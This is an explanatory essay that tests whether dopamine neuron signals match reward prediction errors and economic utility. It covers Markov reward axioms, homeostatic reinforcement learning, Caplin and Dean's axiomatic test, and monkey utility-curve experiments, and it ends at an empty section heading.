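Bowling and colleagues introduced the axiom of *temporal γ-indifference*. Suppose a meal is worth 10 and a snack 2, and an hour's wait has no value in itself but halves the value of whatever follows, so γ is 0.5. One gamble offers a 2/3 chance of the meal after an hour and a 1/3 chance of the snack now. Another offers a 2/3 chance of the snack after an hour and a 1/3 chance of the meal now. Both are worth 4, so the person should be indifferent between them. The axiom requires this kind of indifference for every pair of futures and every possible first step, with the odds set by γ. Bowling and colleagues prove that a person's preferences satisfy this axiom and the original four if and only if some Markov reward and discount reproduce those preferences. They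 also formalised the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

The temporal-difference equation that Schultz and colleagues compared with dopamine neurons has a single discount factor, γ, so it relies on the fourth row of the table. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) argues that reasonable preferences can fail to fit a fixed discount. He imagines someone walking forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and the walker can jump down a level but never climb back up. These values don't seem irrational, but a model with one state for each path and a fixed discount cannot represent them. If it gives the best plans their correct values, it has to put two of the three paths in the wrong order, whatever the discount. Pitis's axioms allow the discount to vary, and even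 to exceed 1 at some steps, provided that the distant future still counts for less and less.

Other preferences can't be represented by any Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a task with two situations and two actions, in which the learner must take a different action in each situation but either assignment is acceptable. Someone who wants fish at lunch and pasta at dinner, or the reverse, but not the same dish twice, has a preference like this. A sum of rewards makes both orders optimal only if fish and pasta are equally rewarding at lunch and equally rewarding at dinner, but then eating fish twice is also optimal. The preference violates temporal γ-indifference, because the value of pasta at dinner depends on what the person had for lunch. As with the payments, the problem disappears if the state at dinner includes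 a record of lunch.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are. They generated random sets of acceptable behaviours in small artificial environments, 200 at a time, and checked whether any Markov reward would make exactly the behaviours in each set optimal. In nearly every type of environment, some sets had no such reward. The result shows that the failures are not confined to a few contrived examples, although random sets are a poor guide to what animals want.

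Some goals violate the original axioms instead. Suppose a bird wants as many berries as possible while keeping its risk of being caught to at most 10 per cent. One bush offers 3 berries at no risk and another offers 5 at a risk of 15 per cent, so the bird prefers the first. Now suppose a storm has a 50 per cent chance of keeping the bird in its nest. Its overall risk from planning to visit the second bush falls to 7.5 per cent, so it should now prefer that plan. Under the independence axiom, the storm should not change its preference. Bowling and colleagues show that such limits can also violate continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the reward hypothesis excludes goals that a person cannot compare or cannot measure on one scale, which is the familiar objection to completeness.

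So reward and utility can be the same quantity only for someone whose preferences satisfy all these conditions. Experiments on people count against some of them. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals may be rational even when their behaviour is not. This defends the reward hypothesis as a claim about goals, but it is less helpful to neuroscientists, who have to explain the behaviour.

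### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even when a reward function exists, choices may not reveal which one an animal has. Doubling every reward doesn't change which choice is best, and the same is true of utility. But adding a constant to every reward can change it. If one task brings a single reward of 5 and another brings three rewards of 1, the first is better by 5 to 3. If every reward rises by 2, the second becomes better by 9 to 7. Unlike utility, reward has a meaningful zero whenever the number of steps can vary.

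A more serious ambiguity comes from rewards for progress. Imagine a rat that is three steps from some food. It might receive rewards of 0, 0 and 1, because only the food is rewarding, or it might receive 1/3 for each step towards the food and lose 1/3 for each step back. The best behaviour is the same in both cases. More generally, one can give every state a number Φ, called a *potential*, and add γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward. Along any route from the same starting point to the end, where Φ is zero, these additions come to the same total, so they never change which route is best. Milosevic, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *The Dually Flat Geometry of Planning as Inference*, accordingly treat rewards that differ by such an addition as equivalent. (They also interpret the temporal-difference error as an estimate of marginal utility, but they mean the benefit of visiting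 a state slightly more often, not the benefit of another drop of juice.)

Recording prediction errors from a trained rat would not resolve the ambiguity either. When rewards change by a potential, the correct learned values change by the opposite amount, and the two changes cancel in the error. In the example, the learned values before each step are 1, 1 and 1 if only the food is rewarding, but 1, 2/3 and 1/3 if progress is. Every expected step then produces an error of zero under both accounts. If the food is missing, the error is −1 under both, because under the second account the rat also loses the 2/3 it has already received for progress. The errors differ early in training, before the values have adjusted, and the learned values differ throughout, so a neuroscientist would need to measure one of these to tell the two reward functions apart.

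Choices also confuse reward with patience. Pitis proves that for any fixed discount below 1, some reward function gives the best behaviour exactly its correct utility:

R(state, action) = U*(state, action) − γ·E[U*(next state)]

U* is the utility of acting optimally from then on. Each value of the discount factor γ gives a different reward function, but the same behaviour is optimal under all of them. A pigeon that takes a small amount of grain now instead of a large amount later may care little about the future or may have little use for the extra grain.

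A reward that explains only one pattern of behaviour is trivial to find. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that any fixed policy is optimal if the reward is +1 for doing what the animal does in each state and −1 for doing anything else. Saying that an animal maximises *some* reward therefore explains very little. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) conclude that a reward of, say, 7 has meaning only through the preferences it helps to express. They conclude this partly because the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary.

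Bowling and colleagues prove that, in principle, preferences over all possible histories determine the reward function up to its unit. For instance, a history that stops after the rat's second step is worth 0 if only food is rewarding and 2/3 if progress is, so preferences about that history would distinguish the two reward functions. But as Pitis observes, a real decision-maker chooses only between futures that begin where it is now. It never compares arbitrary segments of a history, so its choices are consistent with a set of reward functions rather than just one.

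### What sets reward in an animal?

Biology may narrow that set by supplying an independent account of what reward is. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the body's need to keep quantities such as glucose and temperature near their ideal levels, or set points. They call the overall distance from these set points the *drive*:

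D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Each h is the current level of one quantity and each h* is its set point. The constants n and m control how the deviations combine. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Keramati and Gutkin treat this reward as the same thing as economic utility. They take n to be larger than m and both to be larger than 1, which gives the reward several of the properties that economists assume. Suppose that n is 4 and m is 2, that an animal's glucose is 10 units too low and that each mouthful of food supplies 2 units:

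| Mouthful | Distance from set point afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 64 | 36 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 28 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 (too high) | 4 | −4 |

Marginal utility diminishes without an assumed utility curve for food. A hungrier animal gets more reward from the same mouthful, and eating too much is a punishment. Needs also interact. If the animal is also 10 units short of water, the reward from the first mouthful of food drops from 36 to about 23.

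This reward also has the form that made the learner in the payments example base its choices on its total. The first two mouthfuls bring rewards of 36 and 28, which add up to 64, the same as one mouthful of twice the size. The animal's body keeps the running total, so the animal can use a Markov reward as long as its state includes how hungry it is.

Without discounting, however, the sum of these rewards depends only on where the animal starts and finishes. An animal that nearly starved on the way would do just as well as one that stayed healthy. Discounting changes this. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step, the discounted sum of rewards is:

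D₀ − (1 − γ)·(D₁ + γ·D₂ + γ²·D₃ + …)

When γ is below 1, the animal maximises its reward by minimising the discounted sum of its future drives, so seeking reward and staying healthy become the same goal. When γ is 1, that sum has a weight of zero. Keramati and Gutkin infer that animals need to discount future rewards to stay healthy. That conclusion depends on defining reward as a *change* in drive. If the reward at each moment were the negative of the drive, an animal would try to stay near its set points even without discounting.

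The model can also explain behaviour that begins before the body needs anything. In one experiment, animals received a cue each day and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The cooling was marked on the first day but gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the animals received the cue without the ethanol and their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance. A feedback system that reacts only to existing deviations would not warm up early, but Keramati and Gutkin's simulated learner does, because this reduces the later deviation and so earns more reward. The simulation shows that drive reduction is enough to explain the learning, though other definitions of reward might also produce it. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the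 theory to dopamine responses that change with an animal's need for salt.

Food takes time to affect the body, but an animal needs to connect that effect with a flavour it tasted earlier, which is a practical difficulty for the theory. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use taste and smell to estimate how much a food will reduce the drive. But an animal would first have to learn which flavours go with which nutrients. The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026) describes a newly discovered pathway that could help, in which specialised neurons trigger dopamine release in the left amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe. Хусаинов (2026) reports in *Почему мы постепенно начинаем любить горький кофе* that nutrients in the gut of mice cause a slow, lasting release of dopamine in part of the amygdala. Mice without this signal ate normally but did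 not come to prefer a new flavour. Two small studies found similar activity in people.

These results suggest that the brain registers what food supplies to the body and uses the information to change later preferences. They don't establish that the signal measures drive reduction, which would require the signal to shrink as the animal's deficit shrinks. The slow release differs from the brief dopamine responses that resemble prediction errors, so it may be closer to the reward term in the equation than to the error.

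Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, in *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019), extended the idea of bodily set points to goals in general, since hunger and thirst cannot account for everything people want. They proposed that animals keep track of their current and desired states and try to reduce the distance between them along several dimensions at once. On this view, £100 could be worth a great deal to someone who is £100 short of a deposit on a flat, and much less to them once they have paid it.

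Economists usually treat a person's utility function as stable enough that they can measure it in one set of choices and use it to predict another. But if reward depends on the distance from a set point or a goal, the function changes as the animal eats, drinks or makes progress. In the table above, the fifth mouthful is worth a ninth as much as the first. A researcher who wants to compare a monkey's utility for juice with the firing of its neurons therefore needs to measure both while the monkey is about equally thirsty.

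## Can the prediction-error theory be tested with axioms?

An animal's choices usually fit many different reward functions, so most researchers testing whether dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors have guessed what the animal finds rewarding. In the 2000s, two economists devised a test that doesn't require this guess, and others have since applied it to brain scans in people and to dopamine release in rats.

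### What a fitted model assumes

In the usual test, a researcher chooses a model, calculates the error it implies on every trial and looks for brain activity that rises and falls with those errors. Dean (2010), in *Axiomatic Models in Economics and Neuroscience*, lists the assumptions this involves. Reward could be money, the volume of juice or some curved function of either. Predictions could come from temporal-difference learning or from Bayesian updating, which revises probabilities using new evidence, and both need starting values. The neural response could follow the difference between reward and prediction or between their logarithms.

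In one of Dean's examples, O'Doherty and colleagues scanned thirsty people in 2003 while showing them symbols that signalled tasty or neutral juice. They set reward equal to how much people said they liked the juice. The difference between this reward and the predictions from temporal-difference learning correlated with activity in the ventral striatum.

If they had found no correlation, any of these assumptions might have been wrong instead of the theory. A positive result is also hard to interpret, because a false model can still correlate with the data. Dean imagines someone who prefers fewer calories on weekdays and more at weekends. No single utility function for snacks fits this person's choices, but a regression of choice on calories could still give a significant result. Tests of dopamine theories have the same problem. In *Neuroeconomics Lecture 1*, Dean lists rival theories, including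 one on which dopamine signals salience, meaning how much an event stands out. An unexpected reward both stands out and produces a large prediction error, so the two theories often predict similar activity.

### The three axioms

Economists had already faced this difficulty with utility, which they cannot observe either. They can look for choices that no utility function explains, such as ones that violate transitivity, without having to guess a particular function. Caplin and Dean (2007), in *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning*, applied this approach to dopamine, partly to answer economists who held that brain data could neither support nor refute an economic model. Caplin and Dean discussed the approach at greater length in *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics* (2008).

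They consider a person or animal that holds a lottery with known probabilities and then receives one of its prizes. The data form a *response function*, d(z, p), which is the size of the dopamine response when prize z comes from lottery p. It covers only pairs that can occur, so a lottery between an apple and a banana has no response for a cherry. The prediction-error theory fits the data if one can find a number r for every prize and lottery, and a rule E for combining them, such that:

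d(z, p) = E(r(z), r(p))

Here r(z) is the *experienced reward* of the prize and r(p) is the *predicted reward* of the lottery. For a sure prize, the two are equal. E must rise with experienced reward, fall with predicted reward, and give the same response whenever the two are equal. E need not be the difference between them, and r need not be an amount of money or juice.

If such numbers exist, the responses must satisfy three axioms:

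- **Coherent prize dominance.** If one prize gives a bigger response than another when both come from the same lottery, it does so in every lottery that offers both.
- **Coherent lottery dominance.** If a prize gives a bigger response when it comes from one lottery than from another, so does every other prize that both lotteries offer.
- **No-surprise equivalence.** All sure prizes give the same response.

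Suppose that the only prizes are a win and a loss, and that an experimenter records these responses:

| Lottery | Response to a win | Response to a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a win | 3 | −2 |
| 75% chance of a win | 2 | −3 |
| Sure win | 0 | – |
| Sure loss | – | 0 |

The win gives the bigger response in both uncertain lotteries, so the responses satisfy coherent prize dominance. Each prize gives a bigger response when it comes from the 50 per cent lottery than when it comes from the 75 per cent lottery, as coherent lottery dominance requires. The two sure prizes give the same response.

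If a sure win instead gives a response of 1 and a sure loss gives −1, with the other responses unchanged, no-surprise equivalence fails. The signal then depends partly on the prize even when the prize is fully expected, so no choice of r and E can make it a prediction error. The difference would be hard to detect with a correlation, because the six altered responses have a correlation of 0.96 with the original six.

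With only two prizes, these axioms are sufficient as well as necessary, but with more prizes, responses can satisfy them all and still contradict the theory. For example, there could be an apple–banana lottery, a banana–cherry lottery and a cherry–apple lottery. If the banana produces a bigger response when it comes from apple–banana than from banana–cherry, then apple–banana must have the lower predicted reward. Responses to the cherry could likewise imply that banana–cherry has a lower predicted reward than cherry–apple, and responses to the apple could imply that cherry–apple has a lower one than apple–banana. These rankings form a cycle, so no set of predicted rewards can fit all three. But the responses break none of the axioms, because no two of these lotteries share more than one prize.

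Caplin and Dean therefore add two technical conditions. *Uniform continuity* means that small changes in the prizes or the odds change the response only slightly. *Separation* means that if two prizes give different responses in one lottery, the gap between them cannot shrink towards zero in others. Continuity rules out the circle of fruit. If we add a tiny chance of the missing fruit to each lottery, the responses hardly change, so the circle remains. But every lottery now offers all three fruits, so coherent lottery dominance forbids the circle. They prove that, under these two conditions, a prediction-error representation exists if and only if the responses satisfy the three axioms.

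### Reward without a scale

One set of rewards that fits the table is 0 for the loss, 2 for the 50 per cent lottery, 3 for the 75 per cent lottery and 5 for the win. The response is then experienced reward minus predicted reward. But the squares of these numbers, 0, 4, 9 and 25, fit equally well with a different E, because they are in the same order. The 75 per cent lottery is closer to the win than to the loss in the original numbers, but closer to the loss in the squared ones. The axioms do not distinguish between the two sets, so the reward they establish is ordinal, like a utility inferred from choices among guaranteed outcomes.

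Caplin and Dean therefore object to the common practice of treating a bigger dopamine response as a measure of a bigger gap in reward. Doing so requires stronger assumptions, which they set out in two further versions of the theory.

In the *additive* version, the response depends only on the difference between experienced and predicted reward:

d(z, p) = G(r(z) − r(p))

In the additive version, G can be any function that rises with the difference between the reward and its prediction. If a coffee from one lottery produces a bigger response than a cake from another, the coffee must therefore have exceeded its prediction by more. The basic version does not allow that conclusion when both the prize and the lottery differ. Even in the additive version, a response twice as large does not necessarily mean the difference is twice as large, because G may be curved.

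In the *expected-reward* version, the predicted reward of a lottery is the average reward of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. This is the expected utility formula, except that the numbers for the prizes come from dopamine responses instead of choices. If the win is worth 5 and the loss 0, the 50 per cent lottery has a predicted reward of 2.5 and the 75 per cent lottery has 3.75. These numbers also fit the table, as long as the response is not proportional to the error. Winning the 75 per cent lottery is 1.25 better than predicted and gives a response of 2, while winning the 50 per cent lottery is 2.5 better and gives 3. A researcher who assumed a linear response would have wrongly concluded that the signal did not use average reward.

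### Tests with brain scans

*Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) describes an experiment in which Caplin and Dean tested the axioms with the neuroscientists Paul Glimcher and Robb Rutledge. The team scanned 14 people and excluded two who moved too much. Each lottery ended in a $5 win or a $5 loss, and the chance of winning was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. On each trial, the participant chose between one of these lotteries and a decoy. Each person completed 256 trials in the scanner and received $100 to gamble with, plus $35 for taking part.

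The researchers measured activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum that receives a lot of dopamine. They estimated its average response to each of the eight possible combinations of prize and lottery, then plotted these responses against the chance of winning, with one line for wins and one for losses. The axioms require that the lines do not cross, that they slope in the same direction, and that the response to a sure win equals the response to a sure loss. The accumbens responses met all three requirements.

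Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010) extended the test to other regions in *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model*. They probably used the same scans, since Dean presented results for the accumbens and the insula together that year, from 12 people and 2,975 trials. Activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex satisfied the axioms. Activity in the anterior insula did not, so it cannot be a prediction error, however reward and prediction are defined. Rutledge and colleagues suggested that it might instead reflect how salient an outcome is.

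A more recent experiment supports something like this. *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error* (2025) reports that the region responded more to a pleasant liquid after a cue that gave it even odds than after a cue that made it certain. It also responded more to the liquid's absence when that was uncertain, and the same was true of an unpleasant liquid. If a signal grows with surprise whatever the outcome, its response to a win falls as winning becomes more likely, while its response to a loss rises. These opposite changes violate coherent lottery dominance.

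An experiment needs lotteries with several different odds to detect a surprise signal. Suppose the only uncertain lottery has even odds, winning and losing it both give a response of 1, and sure prizes give 0. These responses satisfy the axioms, because we can treat the win and the loss as equally rewarding and give the lottery a lower predicted reward than either. The basic theory allows this because it doesn't require the predicted reward to lie between the rewards of the prizes, although the expected-reward version does. Adding lotteries with a 25 or 75 per cent chance of winning would reveal the surprise signal.

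Exact axioms are also easy to break by accident. In an experiment on choice that Dean cites, only 22 of 93 people were perfectly consistent with utility maximisation over 50 choices, although 91 were more consistent than 95 per cent of simulated random choosers. Brain scans are noisy too, so researchers use statistics to decide whether average responses differ. With such tests, no-surprise equivalence is the easiest axiom to pass, because researchers only have to find no difference between responses to sure prizes, and a small sample could miss one. Dean is suitably cautious, writing "We cannot reject the class of RPE models."

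The researchers also pooled the data as though they came from a single person. If half the participants had responded more to a sure win and the other half more to a sure loss, the average could have satisfied an axiom that every individual violated. Caplin raises the possibility that the accumbens result combines two signals that differ in timing and size. Scans are too slow to separate such signals easily, and they do not measure dopamine.

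### Dopamine release in rats

Hart (2012), in *Neural Representation of Economic Parameters by Dopamine Release*, measured dopamine in the accumbens of rats using voltammetry. Hart published the experiment with Rutledge, Glimcher and Paul Phillips in 2014. The rats chose between two levers. The rich lever gave four food pellets 75 per cent of the time and one pellet otherwise, and the poor lever had the opposite odds. In other sessions, one lever always gave four pellets and the other always gave one, which allowed a test of no-surprise equivalence. Hart recorded from rats only after they had learned to prefer the rich lever. Four rats completed the experiment, with six usable electrodes between them.

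Pellets arrived five seconds after a press, and Hart averaged dopamine release over a 1.1-second window centred two seconds after the reward began. Hart based the window's timing on the rats' responses to unexpected pellets before each session, so it was not chosen to make the data satisfy the axioms.

Hart also made the test stricter. Coherent prize dominance and coherent lottery dominance are both "if … then" statements, so random noise can satisfy them when the "if" part is never true. Hart therefore required evidence for both parts. Four pellets had to evoke more dopamine release than one pellet on both levers, and each prize had to evoke more when it came from the poor lever.

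Dopamine release met the criteria for a prediction error, and it represented positive and negative errors on the same scale. If reward is the number of pellets, the task produces errors of +2.25 and −0.75 on one lever and +0.75 and −2.25 on the other, so positive and negative errors had equal ranges. Some researchers doubt that dopamine neurons can represent negative errors as well as they represent positive ones, because the neurons fire slowly at rest and have much more room to speed up than to slow down. Hart's result suggests that the amount of dopamine released might represent both equally well even if firing rates do not.

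Another experiment in the same thesis limits that conclusion. Rats received cues that predicted food with different probabilities, without having to press a lever. When food came, dopamine release was lower the more likely the food had been, and probability explained more than 40 per cent of the variation. When food did not come, probability explained about 10 per cent or less, which was not statistically significant. If the response to missing food really is the same at all odds, it violates coherent lottery dominance, because the response to food does vary with the odds. But a non-significant slope is only weak evidence that the response is the same. Hart concluded that the balance between positive and negative errors depends on the task and the range of errors; in the lever task, even the worst outcome was a pellet.

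### Electrical recordings from the human accumbens

Stenner, Rutledge and colleagues (2015), in *No unified reward prediction error in local field potentials*, recorded *local field potentials* from the accumbens of six people who had received electrodes there as an experimental treatment for epilepsy. These potentials are changes in voltage that mainly reflect the input to groups of nearby neurons. Unlike scans, the recordings can follow changes within a fraction of a second. The researchers excluded one patient's recordings because they were too noisy.

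The patients made 200 choices about whether to accept a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing money. Possible wins ranged from 25 to 100 euro cents and possible losses from 5 to 200. Stenner and colleagues calculated the prediction error for each outcome and found signals that correlated with it in all five patients. By the usual standard, this correlation would support the theory.

In a gamble with even odds, a win always produces a positive prediction error and a loss a negative one. For example, a gamble to win 100 cents or lose 50 has an expected value of 25 cents, so the errors are +75 and −75. A signal that distinguished only wins from losses would therefore correlate with prediction error without encoding it. A prediction error should also grow with the amount won and shrink as the gamble's expected value rises. Stenner and colleagues separated these influences and found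 that the difference between winning and losing explained the signals better than prediction error did. The size of the outcome had little effect, and expected value had no consistent effect after the outcome appeared.

One patient had a high-frequency signal that varied with the outcome and the expected value in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. But this patient accepted 77 per cent of gambles with a positive expected value and 75 per cent of those with a negative one, so it is unclear what expectation the signal could have reflected. Four of the other patients took expected value into account in their choices. Three of these four had signals related to expected value before the outcome, although the timing and frequency of the signals differed between patients.

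Stenner and colleagues suggest that the accumbens may process expectation and outcome at different times. A scan that adds up several seconds of activity could make the two look like a single error, much as Caplin suspected. This is a serious objection to treating the scans as evidence that neurons in the accumbens receive a ready-made error signal. It challenges Hart's result less, because field potentials do not measure dopamine and depend on many other inputs. The study is also a poor basis for a claim about people in general, because its five patients all had epilepsy and recent surgery, and most were taking several drugs. The task had no sure wins or losses, so it could not test no-surprise equivalence, which a signal that distinguished only wins from losses would fail.

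### Learning and choice

A signal can satisfy the axioms without driving learning. The axioms compare responses to lotteries with fixed predicted rewards, whereas in a Rescorla–Wagner model the prediction changes after every trial. Dean points out that such a model can explain any pattern of responses if the data omit the order of the prizes. To test learning, researchers also need to record the history of rewards.

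Dean sketches three conditions for such data. If one prize produces a bigger response than another after some history, it should do so after every history. Replacing a past prize with a better one should reduce the present response, because the animal now expects more. This reduction should be smaller the longer ago the animal received the replaced prize. Bayer and Glimcher's recordings from monkeys, in which earlier rewards had negative weights that faded with time, show the last two patterns. Dean calls these conditions "pseudo axioms" and does not prove that they are sufficient.

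The axioms allow any source of predictions, so researchers who want to know how the brain forms its predictions still have to compare particular models. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) describes mice choosing between two options in a task whose hidden state switched at random. Models in which the mice updated their beliefs about the probability of each hidden state explained both their choices and their dopamine release better than models without such beliefs.

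The axioms also do not establish that the signal guides choice. The numbers r come from the signal itself, so a region that responded most to losing $5 could satisfy the axioms, and the loss would be ranked as the more rewarding prize. In the accumbens, winning ranked above losing. For a closer link with economics, Caplin and Dean define a *choice-consistent* version of the theory, in which people always choose the available lottery with the highest r. When the only prizes are winning and losing $5, this test is easy to pass, since almost anyone would prefer a higher chance of winning. A more demanding test would use prizes of different sizes, so that choices depended on attitudes to risk.

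*Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, a project at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, takes this approach. In a pilot with 55 people, the researchers used choices between lotteries to measure beliefs about the odds and aversion to risk. They planned to compare these with preferences and beliefs inferred from activity in the ventral striatum, but scanning was still under way when they described the project. Even if choices and brain activity gave the same order of preferences, this would not show that dopamine responses are proportional to differences in utility. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* tests that stronger claim by measuring the utility function from choices under risk.

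## Do dopamine neurons measure reward in units of utility?

Caplin and Dean's three axioms establish only an ordinal scale of reward, so a signal that satisfies them need not increase linearly with utility. Most experiments testing for a linear relationship come from Wolfram Schultz's laboratory in Cambridge, where monkeys worked for juice.

### One scale for different rewards

Dopamine responses increase with the size and probability of a reward, and decrease if it is delayed or bitter, according to the review *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*. But a thirsty monkey always prefers more juice to less, so these results do not separate what the animal likes from how much it gets. *Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions* (Lak, Stauffer and Schultz, 2014) therefore used rewards with no objective order. Each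 picture predicted blackcurrant juice, a second kind of juice or an even chance of either. Each type came in a safe version (0.45 ml) and a risky one (0.3 or 0.6 ml with equal probability).

Two monkeys chose between every pair of the six pictures, and their choices were transitive on average. The researchers then found how much blackcurrant juice each monkey considered as good as each picture.

Both monkeys preferred blackcurrant juice, but monkey B also liked risk, while monkey A was indifferent to it at these amounts. This difference made the neural comparison more informative. Lak and colleagues recorded 77 dopamine neurons while showing the pictures one at a time. The type of juice affected the responses in both animals, but risk affected them only in monkey B. About two thirds of the neurons individually tracked the subjective value of the pictures.

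They recorded another 20 neurons while showing one monkey pictures that predicted either juice or a mash of banana, chocolate and hazelnut. The responses followed the monkey's preferences across the two kinds of reward. *Reward Bases* (2024), which reanalyses these recordings, cautions that results from so few neurons in a single monkey need further verification.

Lak and colleagues expressed every value in millilitres of blackcurrant juice. This puts very different rewards on one scale, but it assumes that the first 0.1 ml of juice is worth the same as the tenth 0.1 ml. Testing whether the monkey values them equally requires a different measurement, one of marginal utility.

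### Building a monkey's utility curve

In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014), Stauffer, Lak and Schultz measured the utility of amounts between 0.1 and 1.2 ml. They used the *fractile method*, which repeatedly divides the utility scale in half. The zero and the unit of utility are arbitrary, so they set u(0.1) at 0 and u(1.2) at 1. An even chance of either amount then has an expected utility of 0.5, and so does its certainty equivalent. On one day the certainty equivalent was 0.76 ml, which gave the first new point on the curve:

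u(0.76) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

That amount then became an outcome in two new gambles. The certainty equivalent of an even chance of 0.1 or 0.76 ml has a utility of 0.25, and that of an even chance of 0.76 or 1.2 ml has a utility of 0.75. Further divisions gave seven to nine points, including the two endpoints, and the researchers drew a smooth curve through them without assuming its shape. They repeated the procedure on 14 days with one monkey and 15 with the other.

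To find each certainty equivalent, the researchers had the monkey choose between a gamble and a sure amount of juice. The sure amount rose whenever the monkey took the gamble and fell whenever it refused, in steps that shrank as the monkey switched back and forth. A monkey could in theory exploit this by taking gambles to drive up the next sure offer, so they repeated some measurements with sure amounts that did not depend on earlier choices, and found the same attitudes to risk.

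If utility rose linearly with amount, 0.76 ml would have a utility of 0.6 instead of 0.5. On that day, the first 0.66 ml above the minimum added as much utility as the last 0.44 ml. Both monkeys' average utility curves were S-shaped (convex for small amounts, roughly straight in the middle and concave for large amounts). The monkeys therefore sought risk when the stakes were low and avoided it when they were high. For example, they valued an even chance of 0.1 or 0.4 ml above its average of 0.25 ml, but an even chance of 0.9 or 1.2 ml below its average of 1.05 ml.

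In the fractile method, each point depends on the ones before it, so an error in the first certainty equivalent distorts the rest. Stauffer and colleagues tested their curves on 12 gambles they had not used to build them. The curves predicted the monkeys' certainty equivalents well, and their curvature still improved the predictions after the researchers removed the effect of each gamble's average payout.

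### The same surprise at different points on the curve

The researchers next recorded from 83 dopamine neurons, 52 in one monkey and 31 in the other. On each trial a picture signaled one of three gambles, and 1.5 seconds later the monkey received one of that gamble's two amounts. The larger amount was always 0.15 ml more than the gamble's average, but the three gambles lay on different parts of the utility curve.

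| Gamble at even odds | Average | Error when the larger amount comes | Error as a share of the average | Effect size of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0.25 ml | 0.15 ml | 60% | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.65 ml | 0.15 ml | 23% | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 1.05 ml | 0.15 ml | 14% | 0.6 |

The effect size is the difference between the response and the neurons' resting activity, in standard deviations. The response was largest for the middle gamble, where the utility curve was steepest. If the neurons had signalled errors in volume, the responses to all three gambles would have been equal. If they had signalled errors as a proportion of the expected amount, the responses would have decreased from the first gamble to the last.

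Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, calls the quantity that would explain this pattern the *utility prediction error*, which is the utility of the reward received minus the expected utility. For an even gamble between a low and a high amount, the error when the high amount arrives is:

u(high) − ½·[u(high) + u(low)] = ½·[u(high) − u(low)]

This error is half the rise in utility between the two amounts. The amounts differ by 0.3 ml in all three gambles, so the error is largest where that increase adds the most utility. This is why Stauffer and colleagues describe the responses as reflecting marginal utility. In reinforcement-learning terms, the error is the usual reward prediction error with utility as the reward.

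The timing of the juice complicated the measurement because the monkey could recognise the larger amount only when juice kept flowing after the smaller amount would have ended. At the valve's flow rate, this took about 25 milliseconds for the smallest gamble and 225 for the largest. The researchers measured each response from that moment and used simulations to rule out the timing as an explanation. A simple effect of the longer wait would probably also have made responses rise or fall steadily across the gambles, but they peaked in the middle.

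In a separate test, 37 other neurons responded to juice that arrived without warning, in 12 different amounts. The predicted utility was close to zero, so the utility prediction error was essentially the utility of the juice. The average responses had correlations of 0.94 and 0.97 with the two monkeys' utility curves. A gentle S-curve can have a correlation of 0.99 with a straight line, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem that the responses matched the shape of the utility curves.

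The S-shape of these responses could also come from how the neurons convert prediction errors into firing. A neuron that barely responds to small errors and approaches its maximum firing rate for large ones would produce an S-curve even if reward were measured by volume. Caplin and Dean's additive theory allows for this, but this can't explain the different responses to the three gambles. If reward were measured by volume, the gambles would produce identical errors and so identical responses, however the neurons converted errors into firing. The gambles are therefore much stronger evidence for utility than the unpredicted juice.

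### Training a learning model on the recordings

To see what an animal could learn from these responses, Stauffer and colleagues also used the dopamine responses to unpredicted juice as the rewards in a temporal-difference model. They trained the model on two gambles, one that gave 0.5 or 0.8 ml and one that gave 0.1 or 1.2 ml, with the two outcomes of each gamble equally likely. Both gambles average 0.65 ml, so a model rewarded by volume would value them equally. The model trained on dopamine responses learned a higher value for the riskier gamble, which the first monkey also preferred. The same was true for the second monkey, with gambles that both averaged 0.55 ml.

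Because learned values settle near the average reward, the model learns a higher value for the riskier gamble whenever the responses to 0.1 and 1.2 ml average more than those to 0.5 and 0.8 ml. The researchers ran 2,000 simulations of 1,000 trials each for each gamble. The difference between the gambles had a p-value below 10⁻²⁵⁴, but it was that small mostly because there were so many simulations, which were based on recordings from only 16 neurons in the first monkey.

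The simulation shows that an animal could acquire an attitude to risk from an ordinary learning rule, without calculating a utility curve. In both monkeys, real dopamine neurons responded more to the picture for the riskier gamble, as the model predicted. They didn't seem to be signalling risk itself, because a gamble and a sure reward of similar utility produced similar responses. Stauffer and colleagues accept that these results don't show that the brain's utilities originate in dopamine neurons. The neurons may receive values that another region has already computed.

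### Negative errors and single neurons

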